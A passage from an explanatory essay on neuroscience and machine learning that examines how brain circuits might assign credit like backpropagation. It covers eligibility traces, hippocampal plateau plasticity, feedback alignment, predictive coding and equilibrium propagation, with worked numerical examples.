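and the weight then changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, M(t)\, E_{ij}(t)$$

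Here $\gamma$ is the fraction of the trace, between 0 and 1, that remains after each time step, $\alpha$ sets how much new activity adds to the trace, and $M$ is the modulating signal. Suppose joint activity raises a trace from 0 to 1, and 90% of the trace remains after each tenth of a second. After one second it has fallen to about 0.35. If a reward then makes $M$ equal to 1, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.035. A disappointment that makes $M$ equal to −1 would lower the weight by the same amount. Without a modulating signal, the trace fades and the weight doesn't change.

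Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues suggest in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018) that $M$ could represent reward, punishment, surprise or novelty, and that bursts of neuromodulators such as dopamine could carry it. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (2025) models this kind of learning in birdsong by simulating a cell reconstructed in three dimensions. One input marks a 10-millisecond note in the song, and another signals a random variation in how the bird sings it. If the second input arrives about 15 milliseconds after the first, calcium rushes into the synapse and starts a trace. If the variation improves the song, dopamine follows and acts on the trace.

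When $M$ is a single number broadcast to a whole region, one attempt doesn't reveal which synapses helped. Suppose two synapses each have a trace of 0.35. One pushed the output toward the target by 3, and the other pushed it away by 1. The overall result is good, so both grow stronger by 0.035. The rule can distinguish them only over many attempts, as activity at the helpful synapse coincides with reward more often. This is similar to changing all the weights at random and measuring the loss, and it has the same problem with noise.

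### One event that strengthens inputs from seconds earlier

The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place. In *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017) recorded the voltage inside 27 cells in CA1, part of the hippocampus, while mice ran laps on a treadmill. At first none of the cells fired at any particular place. Then each had one or more plateau potentials, which are long-lasting voltage events in the dendrites, the branches that receive a cell's inputs. The plateaus happened naturally in seven cells, and the researchers caused them in the other 20 by injecting current.

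On later laps, each cell's voltage began to rise an average of 3.8 seconds before the mouse reached the place where the plateau had occurred, and the cell fired there. Natural plateaus took an average of 1.4 laps to have this effect. The strengthened inputs had not helped to fire the cell before the plateau. The cell had produced about one spike every ten seconds over the 180 centimetres leading up to it.

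Bittner and colleagues used running speed to check the timing. If the synapses respond to anything active within a few seconds of a plateau, a faster mouse should end up with a wider field, because it covers more ground in that time. Faster mice did have wider fields, and the slope of the relationship was 2.5 seconds, so every extra 10 centimetres per second widened the field by about 25 centimetres. With a window of tens of milliseconds, the same increase in speed would have widened it by less than a centimetre.

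They then tested the rule in slices of hippocampus, where they controlled both sides of the synapse. They stimulated incoming fibres with a short train of ten pulses and caused a plateau in the receiving cell before, during or after it, five times in all. When the two coincided, the connection became about 3.1 times as strong. The strengthening faded with a time constant of 1.31 seconds for inputs before the plateau and 0.69 seconds for inputs after it. By those figures, an input 0.75 seconds before the plateau should become about 2.2 times as strong, and the measured value was 2.16. A second set of fibres, which they did not stimulate during the pairings, showed no significant change.

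Bittner and colleagues named the effect behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. There are signs of it in natural learning too. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* (2022), silent cells acquired place fields abruptly, after an average of 22.6 laps. They had been active at the relevant location in only 1.2 of those laps, which is hard to explain by gradual strengthening through repeated joint firing.

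#### Strong synapses weaken

Milstein and colleagues repeated the procedure in 24 cells that already had place fields. A plateau at a new location usually moved the field there by strengthening inputs near the plateau and weakening those that had supported the old field. To test whether the weakening happened because the cell had been firing in its old field, they raised the voltage of eight silent cells, which made them fire, and lowered the voltage of five place cells, which stopped them from firing almost completely. The silent cells' inputs still only strengthened, and the place cells' old inputs still weakened.

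What did seem to matter was how strong each synapse was already. Their model is

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = (W_{\max} - W)\,k_+\,q_+(ET \cdot IS) \;-\; W\,k_-\,q_-(ET \cdot IS)$$

$ET$ is an eligibility trace that depends only on the sending cell's activity, and $IS$ is a slowly fading instructive signal from the plateau. The functions $q_+$ and $q_-$ increase with the overlap between the two, and $k_+$ and $k_-$ set the rates of strengthening and weakening. Suppose $W_{\max}$ is 3, and for a given delay the strengthening and weakening factors come to 0.2 and 0.1 over one plateau. A weight of 1 then changes by 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = +0.3, and a weight of 2.8 changes by −0.24. A weight of 2 does not change, so the rule is stable without any extra constraint.

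Unlike the trace in the usual three-factor rule, this one doesn't require the receiving cell to fire. The receiving cell's voltage still matters, though. When Milstein and colleagues lowered it by about 50 millivolts, far more than happens naturally, the synapses strengthened less. Bittner and colleagues had also found that blocking NMDA receptors, which respond to both transmitter and local voltage, removed 84% of the effect. The synapse appears to need a local change in voltage, which its own input can produce.

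#### How general the rule is

Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, used light to activate single CA1 cells at chosen places in a virtual environment, and the cells came to represent those places. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (2026) reports a similar result for smells. New responses to odours followed plateau-like events, whether those events arose naturally or the researchers caused them.

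Outside CA1 the evidence is more mixed. *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (2025) reports that single plateaus in the mouse visual cortex caused rapid, lasting changes in cells' responses to images. But in CA3, the part of the hippocampus next to CA1, plateaus rarely create new place fields, according to *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* (2026). The molecular machinery that reads such long traces is still unknown, as *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (2026) points out.

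A plateau is specific to one cell, so it is more selective than a broadcast reward. *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus* (2025) reports that plateaus in CA1 are driven by input from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's information. Bittner and colleagues speculate that unfamiliar events, rewards and punishments make the accompanying bursts of firing more likely. But a plateau isn't an error signal like the one in backpropagation, because whether a synapse strengthens or weakens depends on its timing and existing strength, not on whether the cell's activity was too high or too low for the task.

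### Neighbouring neurons and distant layers

According to one argument, a neuron in the brain updates using only signals from its neighbours, whereas an update in backpropagation depends on every layer up to the output. On this view, an error changes the nearest neurons first and spreads further only if it keeps happening, so rare events never correct the parts of the mind furthest from the senses.

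The recursion for error signals uses only a unit's own slope, the weights to the units it feeds, and those units' error signals, so the first half of the contrast is wrong. Suppose the output unit of the two-weight network fed fifty further layers instead of giving the final answer. If its error signal were still −2, the hidden unit's error signal would still be −2 × 0.5 = −1, whatever the fifty layers contained. Distant layers matter only through their effect on the unit's neighbours, and according to the argument, the same is true of neurons.

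To change in the right direction, a synapse needs more from its neighbours than activations and weights. In the two-weight network, the activations are 1, 2 and 1 whatever the target is. If the target is 3, the hidden unit's error signal is −1 and $w_1$ should rise to 2.1. If the target is −1, the output's error signal is +2, the hidden unit's is +1, and $w_1$ should fall to 1.9. The activations and weights are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those numbers can be right both times. Information about the target has to arrive through what Baldi and Sadowski call a learning channel.

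In a brain, ordinary activity could carry the error, if feedback from later stages changes the firing of a neuron's neighbours once the outcome is known. The neuron's update would then depend only on its neighbours, but this would not limit how far an error could travel.

The slow spread of corrections is a separate assumption, which would hold if each neuron passed an error on only after its own synapses had changed. Backpropagation also sends errors back one layer at a time, but they reach every layer before the next example arrives. If each step in a brain took 10 milliseconds, an error could cross 20 stages in a fifth of a second. Distance alone would not stop errors from travelling that far, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

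### Objections to backpropagation in the brain

*The recent excitement about neural networks* (Crick, 1989) was an early criticism of backpropagation as an account of how the brain learns. Several objections have accumulated since then, and some remain stronger than others.

Weight transport was long the most prominent objection, because a brain's return connections would have to keep matching its forward ones. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* (2024) still treats it as a significant problem, even though most of the other objections have been partly answered. But learning doesn't need an exact match. With a return weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the hidden unit's error signal is −0.6 instead of −1, and $w_1$ still moves in the right direction, to 2.06. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) found that even random return weights can carry useful teaching signals through several layers,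 and *The brain as a blueprint* reports that sharing only the signs of the weights comes close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet in some cases. The objection still holds against exact backpropagation, but it is much weaker against approximate versions.

The objection about separate phases has also weakened. A brain can't stop processing to run a backward pass, but errors and inputs might arrive at the same time on different parts of a cell. In cortical pyramidal neurons, sensory inputs tend to arrive near the cell body and feedback on the distant dendrites. Circuit models use this arrangement, and the one in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) learns continuously, without separate phases.

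Storing activations looks like less of a problem for the brain now that there is good evidence for eligibility traces, which seem to let a synapse keep a rough record of its recent input for seconds. With the 1.31-second time constant from the slice experiments, an activation of 1 from two seconds ago leaves about the same trace as an activation of 0.22 now, and a synapse that has only the trace can't distinguish the two.

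Error signals also have to be positive or negative, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes, and most neurons either excite their targets or inhibit them. This constraint is not very restrictive, because a cell can signal a negative error by firing below its usual rate, or excitation and inhibition can carry opposite signs. *The brain as a blueprint* adds that artificial networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units can train as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that inhibition centres and standardises the excitatory signals. It is harder to meet the requirement that the error signal not disturb the activity it is meant to correct. Error signals never do so in ordinary backpropagation, but learning signals in living brains strongly influence activity.

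The need to wait for the whole pass remains a strong objection to backpropagation in the brain. Suppose a signal takes 100 milliseconds to cross ten stages and the error takes another 100 to come back. A computer waits for both to finish before it processes the next example, but the eyes keep sending new images. By the time the error reaches the first stage, the traces there already mix the old image with newer ones.

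Sequences are harder still for a synapse to handle, because backpropagation through time pairs the activation at each step with the error signal for that step. In the earlier example of one recurrent unit with a weight of 2, the activations 1, 2 and 4 were paired with error signals of −8, −4 and −2, which gave a gradient of −24. A trace that added up the activations would hold 7, and multiplying it by the final error of −2 gives −14. This has the right direction but the wrong size, and in a network with many units the direction can be wrong too. A brain might manage with such approximations over a few hundred milliseconds, but it is much harder to see how it could match the exact calculation over minutes.

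Nobody knows which losses an animal's cortex reduces, if any. Programmers choose an artificial network's loss and supply its targets, but an animal's only overall objective may be survival. The brain could still use backpropagation, but the idea is hard to test because an error signal has no definite meaning until we know what counts as an error.

*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reviews circuit models that approximate backpropagation using only the activity on either side of each synapse. These models show that the objections to backpropagation in the brain don't rule out something like it. Experiments would need to measure whether neurons receive the signals it would require.

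### Individual teaching signals or one broadcast signal

Dopamine and other neuromodulators reach large groups of cells at once. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from such signals "works, but it's inefficient", because all the neurons and synapses get essentially the same signal. Backpropagation gives each unit its own signal. To look for individual signals in an animal, researchers have to know which way each neuron should change, and they usually don't know this for natural skills.

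Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by inventing the skill that the mice had to learn. A later version from Harnett's laboratory appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. The researchers picked eight or ten neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex and divided them at random into two equal groups, P+ and P−. A computer read the neurons' activity through a microscope and rotated a striped pattern on a screen according to the average activity of P+ minus that of P−. If the mouse made the stripes horizontal within 28 seconds, it received sugar water.

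The design makes the correct error signals easy to work out. Suppose the target difference is 3, and the averages are 2 for P+ and 1 for P−, a difference of 1. Using the same loss as in the two-weight network, the loss changes at a rate of −2 with the P+ average and +2 with the P− average. Individual signals should therefore have opposite signs in the two groups, while a broadcast signal would be the same for both.

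Six mice learned the task over about two weeks, mainly by reducing the activity of P− neurons while P+ neurons stayed about as active as before. Throughout, Francioni and colleagues recorded each neuron near its cell body and further up its main dendrite. The two places usually became active together, so they fitted a line to predict the size of each dendritic event from the size of the event near the cell body. They then studied the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted size of the dendritic event. If the line predicted 4 and the dendrite reached 5, the residual was +1, a sign of extra input to the dendrite.

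P+ neurons had larger residuals when the error was shrinking than when it was growing, and P− neurons showed the reverse. The pattern appeared in all six mice, and it held in neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions. A single broadcast signal is hard to reconcile with this result, because the two groups were mixed together in the same patch of cortex and had been assigned their roles at random.

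The residuals were much less clear-cut for individual events. A classifier correctly predicted success or failure 57% of the time from the residuals in the two seconds before a trial ended, compared with 50% for guessing. It correctly distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time from the residuals in the two seconds after the mouse reached the target or ran out of time.

Francioni and colleagues also tested whether the signals matter for learning. In other mice, they used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress the upper dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice learned less well. The researchers had recalibrated the task with the light on, so lower activity had not simply put the target out of reach. But the light affected dendrites in general and stayed on throughout the task, so the experiment is stronger evidence that learning depends on normal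 dendritic activity than that it depends on the opposite signals in particular.

The results also only partly resemble backpropagation. The residuals followed changes in the error rather than the error itself, and Francioni and colleagues say the results could fit difference target propagation, a rival method that sends back desired activations instead of error signals. They also leave open how much the dendritic activity instructs changes in synapses and how much it helps the mouse control the stripes from moment to moment. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (2026), a study of mice correcting misdirected licks, also says it is unclear what credit calculations, if any, dendrites perform.

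Individual and broadcast signals may well work together. *The brain as a blueprint* considers global signals such as dopamine unlikely to be the main source of credit assignment, but suggests that they could control when more specific signals take effect. A signal could also be intermediate between the two. In simulations from *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment* (Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues, 2026), error information spreads locally through a network, so neurons with no direct feedback can learn from the neuromodulator concentration around them. This improved learning on three tasks.

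This evidence does not yet show whether errors travel back through several stages of a brain. The neurons in the MIT experiment controlled the stripes directly, so they were more like the output units of an artificial network than its hidden units. Francioni and colleagues say further experiments are needed to find out whether each stage of the cortex calculates its own errors or receives them from the stage above.

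## How brain circuits might deliver error signals to each neuron

On the first example, backpropagation raises the two-weight network's weights in the ratio 1 to 4. A brain circuit wouldn't have to match this ratio exactly. If the steps are small, the loss falls whenever the circuit's changes to all the weights, taken together, point less than 90 degrees away from backpropagation's. Researchers have proposed several circuits that could meet this condition. The error might travel along random connections, in the firing of special error cells, in bursts of spikes, or as a change in ordinary activity from one moment to the next.

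### Random return connections

Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues introduced in 2016, doesn't try to copy the forward weights. It sends errors back through a table of random weights, $R$, that never changes:

$$\delta_l = f'(z_l)\odot\left(R_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}\right)$$

Everything else is as in backpropagation.

In the two-weight network, a return weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5 leaves the overall direction of the changes less than 6 degrees off. A return weight of −0.3 moves $w_1$ the wrong way, to 1.94, but the loss still falls, from 2 to about 0.79, because the output weight gets the correct error without needing a return connection. (Backpropagation brought the loss down to 0.62.)

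In larger networks, the forward weights tend to align with the return weights, so half the hidden weights don't tend to keep moving the wrong way. The same chain without ReLU shows how this happens when both weights start at 0 and the return weight is −0.3. The output is 0 and its error is −3, so the hidden error signal is +0.9, and a step size of 0.1 moves $w_1$ to −0.09. The output weight $w_2$ stays at 0 because the hidden activation was 0. On the second step the hidden activation is −0.09, so the gradient for $w_2$ is −3 × −0.09 = 0.27, and $w_2$ moves to −0.027. It now has the same sign as the return weight, so the hidden unit's error signals have the right sign from then on.

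The return weights influence the hidden activations, which in turn influence the output weights. In a wider network without ReLU, with small starting weights and an error $\delta$ that changes slowly, the output weights $W_2$ change early in training by about

$$\Delta W_2 \approx c\,\delta\,\delta^{\mathsf T} R^{\mathsf T}$$

where $c$ is a positive number. Multiplying by $\delta\,\delta^{\mathsf T}$ never turns a direction around by more than 90 degrees, so $W_2$ gains a component that resembles the transpose of $R$. Backpropagation makes the return weights match the forward ones, whereas here the forward weights drift toward the return ones.

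Feedback alignment can fail in a narrow network. With ReLU, the hidden activation in the chain can't become negative, so $w_2$ never takes on the sign of a negative return weight. *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of failure in a simulated chain of two neurons. In about half the runs, the return weight started with the wrong sign, and feedback alignment drove the forward weights away from their targets.

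Depth is also a problem because errors in the feedback compound. If each layer turned the error signal by 45 degrees in an unrelated direction, the signal would be about 80 degrees off after five layers and almost useless. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several related methods on harder image tasks, including ImageNet, and found that they performed far worse than backpropagation. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) notes this failure but also reports that methods do scale to ImageNet if they keep adjusting the return weights. Fixed random feedback therefore looks like a poor model of learning in a deep network.

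### Return connections that learn

In 1994, John Kolen and Jordan Pollack described the simplest way to adjust the return weights. They gave each forward weight and its return partner the same change at every step, and shrank both by a small fraction. The equal changes don't affect the difference between the two weights, so the shrinking steadily reduces it. For example, a forward weight of 0.5 and a return weight of −0.3 differ by 0.8. If both shrink by 10% per step, the difference is below 0.1 after 20 steps.

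Gierlich and colleagues object that this replaces one transport problem with another, because two separate synapses now have to make identical changes. The same chemical signal can change one real synapse more than another. Shrinking also erases some of what the network has learned.

A synapse could instead measure the forward weight from its effects. Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019), in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment*, use the fact that a neuron either fires or doesn't. Moments when a neuron only just fires are otherwise much like moments when it only just fails to, so any difference in the next neuron's activity is probably due to the spike. The size of that difference is an estimate of the forward weight. Return weights learned this way gave better results than feedback alignment on four image datasets.

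#### Spike-based alignment learning

Gierlich and colleagues' own method, spike-based alignment learning, needs no special stimulation. Suppose neurons A and B connect to each other, and the connection from A to B is stronger. B then tends to respond faster to A than A does to B. Both synapses are exposed to the same spikes, so the spike timing at each synapse carries information about the other's strength.

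The rule reverses the usual form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse weakens when the sending cell fires first and strengthens when the receiving cell fires first, by an amount that fades with the time between the spikes:

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} -\eta\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t \ge 0 \\ +\eta\,e^{\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds, B fires 2 milliseconds after A, and on another occasion A fires 8 milliseconds after B. The first pair of spikes weakens the A-to-B synapse by $0.82\eta$ and the second strengthens it by $0.45\eta$, a net fall of $0.37\eta$. The B-to-A synapse gains the same amount. Over many spikes the two strengths converge. If only the B-to-A synapse follows the rule, its strength moves toward that of the A-to-B synapse, which can still learn from errors.

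The method depends on noise because, without random firing, a weak synapse might never affect when the next neuron fires, and the timing would contain no information about that synapse.

In the two-neuron chain, this rule succeeded in runs where feedback alignment had failed. In one example, the return weight had the wrong sign and the first forward weight moved the wrong way for about five passes through the data. The return weight then changed sign, and the forward weight reversed direction and reached its target. Overall, the chain learned as well as it did when the researchers copied the weights.

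A harder test used a five-layer image network on three datasets, including CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Backpropagation was the most accurate on all three and feedback alignment the least. Spike-based alignment came in between, slightly ahead of both the Kolen–Pollack method and the 2019 spike-based method. Only part of this system resembled a brain, because an ordinary network learned the forward weights by conventional means. A separate spiking network adjusted the return weights, and only in the last three layers. The study has since appeared in *Nature Communications*. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes the aim as understanding brains and building specialised chips, not replacing backpropagation on conventional computers.

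### A feedback path that assembles itself

All these methods pair each forward neuron with its own source of feedback. Real feedback pathways often differ from forward ones in the kinds and numbers of cells they contain, so it is hard to see how a brain would set up and maintain such pairs. *A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that doesn't need them. Forward neurons connect to the next forward layer, and feedback neurons connect to the previous feedback layer. Other connections link the two paths in both directions. All four sets of connections start out random and are learned.

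Each synapse changes in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times a signal at the receiving neuron, and it also shrinks a little at each step. For a forward synapse, that signal is whatever the feedback path delivers to the receiving neuron. For a cross connection, it is the receiving neuron's own activity, much as in Hebb's rule.

Hebb's rule on its own ignores the target, but here one of the two activities it multiplies depends on the error, because the feedback path starts with the error at the output. As learning settles, two ways of carrying a signal back one layer become equivalent. The signal can go back through the transposed forward weights and then cross to the feedback path, or cross first and then go back through the feedback weights. The feedback path therefore behaves as if it contained the forward weights, even though nothing copied them.

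Liao and colleagues prove that, once the cross connections have nearly stopped changing, the forward weights change by approximately

$$\Delta W_l = H_l\,\Delta_{\text{BP}}W_l - \gamma W_l, \qquad H_l = V_l V_l^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{BP}}W_l$ is the change that backpropagation would make, $\gamma$ is the rate of shrinkage, and $V_l$ is the table of connections from the feedback path to the forward path. Multiplying by a table times its own transpose can stretch or squash a direction but can't reverse it, so apart from the shrinkage, small steps still lower the loss.

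The proof assumes that the cross connections are nearly stationary and that the feedback path is at least as wide as the forward one. It also relies on paired cross connections becoming alike because they receive the same changes and shrink at the same rate. Gierlich and colleagues' objection to the Kolen–Pollack method seems to apply here too, since real synapses would not change so uniformly.

The table shows accuracy in percent on four of the seven image datasets.

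| Dataset | Backpropagation | Self-assembling circuit | Feedback alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.36 | 51.91 | 47.85 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 78.20 | 78.50 | 78.03 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 41.00 | 41.50 | 39.29 |
| ChestMNIST (X-rays) | 73.26 | 73.21 | 70.44 |

These results show that the circuit can perform about as well as backpropagation in modest networks. They are little evidence that it performs better, because the differences are small and Liao and colleagues chose the circuit's learning rates from 64 combinations. The baseline is also weak, as ordinary convolutional networks pass 90% on CIFAR-10.

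The most informative tests turned off parts of the circuit. When only the forward weights learned, CIFAR-10 accuracy was about 40%, no better than that of a network with no hidden nonlinearity. Accuracy rose to about 46% when the connections from the feedback path to the forward path also learned, and it matched backpropagation only when all four sets of connections learned. Accuracy also fell substantially when every neuron in a layer received the same single number instead of its own signal, which is consistent with the case for individual teaching signals in the cortex.

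The final version appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. In Michalowski (2026), *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, Liao argues that models of the brain should have to organise themselves, since a brain has no outside designer. This requirement is reasonable, and the circuit meets it more fully than its rivals do. But its designers still chose the four pathways, the learning rule and the ratio of the learning rates, which evolution and development would have had to supply in a brain.

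Experiments can also check the circuit's predictions that all four kinds of connection exist in the cortex and change during learning. Feedback alignment, by contrast, needs no learning in the return connections. In simulations, the circuit worked best when the feedback path had roughly five to eight times as many weights as the forward path. Some real feedback pathways have far more connections than the forward ones, though there could be other reasons for this.

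### Cells that carry the error

In predictive coding, each layer has one population of cells that represents its activations and another that represents errors, the differences between those activations and the values a neighbouring layer predicts. When a target arrives, the network first adjusts its activations until the errors are as small as they can be with the current weights. The weights change only after this, each in proportion to the error at its receiving end times the activation at its sending end.

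In the two-weight network, the input predicts a hidden activation of 2, and a hidden activation of $h$ predicts an output of $0.5h$. With the output held at its target of 3, the hidden activation moves to minimise

$$E = \tfrac12(h-2)^2 + \tfrac12(3-0.5h)^2$$

The minimum is at $h = 2.8$. The hidden error is then 0.8 and the output error is 3 − 1.4 = 1.6. The first weight changes in proportion to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the second in proportion to 1.6 × 2.8 = 4.48. The corresponding changes under backpropagation are 1 and 4, so the two update directions differ by about 4 degrees. They get closer as the target approaches the output. With a target of 1.02, the ratio of the first weight's change to the second's is 1 to 4.02, compared with 1 to 4 under backpropagation.

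In predictive coding, the network's activity settles first, which effectively spreads the error across the network before any weight changes. Some researchers consider this order an advantage in itself. A drawback is that the network has to settle for every example. The standard version also needs matching forward and return weights, so it still requires weight transport.

For a long time, predictive coding networks were hard to train beyond a few layers. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained networks up to 128 layers deep by rescaling the signals between layers, though only on simple image-classification tasks.

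Whether the cortex has such error cells is disputed. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly (2026) argues that the scheme needs separate routes between layers for predictions, outcomes and errors, and that there is no significant evidence of such separation in the heavily interconnected cortex. Also, in the original theory only errors travel up to higher areas, although those areas clearly represent what the animal is seeing.

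The second criticism is weaker than the first because higher areas in predictive coding have activation cells as well as error cells, so they can represent an object even if the signals they receive are errors. The lack of separate pathways is more serious. Defenders can point out that neurons often respond less to expected events than to surprising ones, as error cells should, but neurons that tire with repeated activity could produce the same pattern.

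### Errors in dendrites and bursts

A single cell might carry both kinds of signal by keeping them in different parts of the cell. In one family of models, small inhibitory cells learn to cancel the feedback that reaches a pyramidal cell's upper dendrites. If the feedback is normally 5, the inhibition is also 5 and nothing remains. If a target then raises activity in the next layer and the feedback grows to 6, the leftover 1 serves as the cell's error signal. This signal adjusts the strengths of synapses near the cell body while the cell keeps processing its ordinary inputs. Gierlich and colleagues used a spiking version of this design for their two-neuron chain.

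Each cell must also send its error to the layer below while keeping it distinct from ordinary activity. In a model from Richard Naud, Blake Richards and their colleagues, bursts of closely spaced spikes carry the error. Quanta Magazine's *Neuron Bursts Can Mimic Famous AI Learning Strategy* explains that the upper dendrites respond only to bursts, while the lower ones respond to a burst as they would to a single spike. One stream of spikes can therefore carry sensory information up and teaching signals down at the same time.

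In this model, a synapse strengthens when the receiving cell produces more bursts than usual and weakens when it produces fewer. For example, if two in ten of a cell's firing events are normally bursts, three bursts in the next ten events would strengthen its recently active inputs. Only one burst would weaken them, so the cell can also signal a negative error.

The model learned to solve a standard logic problem that requires hidden units, and it was almost as accurate as backpropagation on image classification. Researchers have since developed spike-based methods to close the remaining gap. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (Wang, Zhangyanxun and colleagues, 2026) presents one that is designed to do so without negative learning signals.

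The mouse experiment from Harnett's laboratory gives dendritic models some support. Francioni and colleagues found that anaesthesia, which reduces feedback from other areas, also reduced the extra dendritic activity that they had interpreted as a teaching signal. The pattern of opposite signs also appeared in some neurons that did not control the stripes, provided their activity was correlated with one of the two groups that did. Those neurons are a bit more like hidden units, but the correlation might explain their signals, so the result does not show that errors travelled back to them.

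### Errors as changes over time

Another possibility is that the network first settles into one state without the right answer, then into another under the influence of that answer. Each neuron's error signal would be the difference between its activity in the two states, so no cell or pathway would carry the error.

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, makes this precise. The connections run both ways with equal strength. The network first settles freely, then settles again while a weak force, of strength $\beta$, nudges the output toward the target. Each weight changes by

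$$\Delta w_{ij} = \frac{\eta}{\beta}\left(a_i^{\beta}a_j^{\beta} - a_i^{0}a_j^{0}\right)$$

where $a^0$ is a unit's activation in the free state and $a^\beta$ its activation in the nudged state. The synapse needs only the activity at its two ends, but at two different times.

Suppose the output of the two-weight network also feeds back to the hidden unit through the weight of 0.5. The hidden unit settles at 2.67 and the output at 1.33, both higher than before because they now excite each other. A nudge of strength 0.1 toward the target of 3 moves them to 2.76 and 1.53. For $w_1$, the formula gives (2.76 − 2.67) ÷ 0.1, which is 0.98 when calculated from the unrounded values. The table compares several cases at a learning rate of 1.

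| Method | Change to $w_1$ | Change to $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient for the two-way network | 1.11 | 7.41 |
| Nudge of 0.01 | 1.10 | 7.33 |
| Nudge of 0.1 | 0.98 | 6.73 |
| Output held at the target, no division by $\beta$ | 0.83 | 6.94 |

Smaller nudges give results closer to the true gradient, but in a brain, a tiny nudge would be hard to distinguish from noise. Holding the output at the target produces a much larger signal, and in this example its direction is still within 2 degrees of the gradient.

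Equilibrium propagation also needs connections of equal strength in both directions. As Montanari and colleagues explain, symmetric connections guarantee that a network of this general type settles, because changes in its activity always lower a quantity called its energy. A circuit with both excitatory and inhibitory neurons can't be symmetric, so it may have no such energy, in which case something else must make it settle. In 2022, Axel Laborieux and Friedemann Zenke used a version of equilibrium propagation on computers to match backpropagation's performance on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

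#### The temporal-derivative account

O'Reilly believes that the neocortex uses a strategy of this kind. The network first predicts what will happen next, and then the actual outcome takes over. Two-way connections spread the change to every layer, and each synapse follows the rule

$$\Delta w = x^+y^+ - x^-y^-$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the activities of the sending and receiving cells, the minus sign marks the prediction phase and the plus sign marks the outcome phase. This is the rule in the last row of the table. If the prediction was right, nothing changes between the two phases, and the weights stay as they are.

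One strength of the account is that it identifies a specific circuit. Cells in the pulvinar, part of the thalamus deep in the brain, receive many ordinary inputs from higher cortical areas and a few exceptionally strong ones from lower areas. O'Reilly proposes that the ordinary inputs produce a prediction in the pulvinar. The strong inputs come from cells that fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, and each burst briefly replaces the prediction with the outcome. The pulvinar sends the prediction and then the outcome back to the cortex, without calculating the difference between them.

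The synapse then has to detect the change. O'Reilly suggests that it compares a fast running average of recent activity with a slow one. Suppose activity rises from a steady 1 to 2 for 100 milliseconds. A fast average with a time constant of 20 milliseconds reaches 1.99, while a slow one with a time constant of 100 milliseconds reaches only 1.63. The difference of 0.36 would strengthen the synapse. A fall from 2 to 1 would give a difference of −0.36 and weaken it. Two enzymes that respond to calcium could provide these averages if CaMKII, which strengthens the synapse, responds faster than DAPK1, which weakens it.

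When activity returns to rest, the slow average stays high longer than the fast one, so the difference changes sign. With simple averages, the positive and negative differences cancel exactly over the whole episode, whatever the pattern of activity. So for this mechanism to work, something must also mark when the synapse uses the difference, or make the synapse's response uneven.

O'Reilly makes the deliberately strong claim that this is the only current theory adequate at the levels of computation, circuits and chemistry. For computation, O'Reilly argues that the cortex presumably approximates backpropagation because no other method is known to scale to human-level abilities. But approximations of backpropagation don't necessarily scale as well as backpropagation itself, as feedback alignment showed. The evidence for this particular approximation comes from spiking simulations of tasks modelled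 on cognitive experiments. These simulations are far smaller than the language models O'Reilly cites in backpropagation's favour.

O'Reilly also dismisses spike-timing rules, partly on the grounds that there is no coherent explanation of why they should be powerful. That criticism is open to challenge, because *Local Spike Timing Enables Gradient-based Learning in Neural Microcircuits* (2026) proves that a synapse can estimate the gradient from local spike timing under demanding conditions. Both cells must fire at steady average rates, and the sending cell's spikes must be uncorrelated with the receiving cell's spikes at other moments. O'Reilly's other criticism, that the classic timing curve doesn't hold for realistic firing patterns, is a real concern for spike-based alignment learning.

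### A test on living synapses

If the temporal-derivative account is right, a synapse should respond to a change in activity but not to a high, constant level. Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026).

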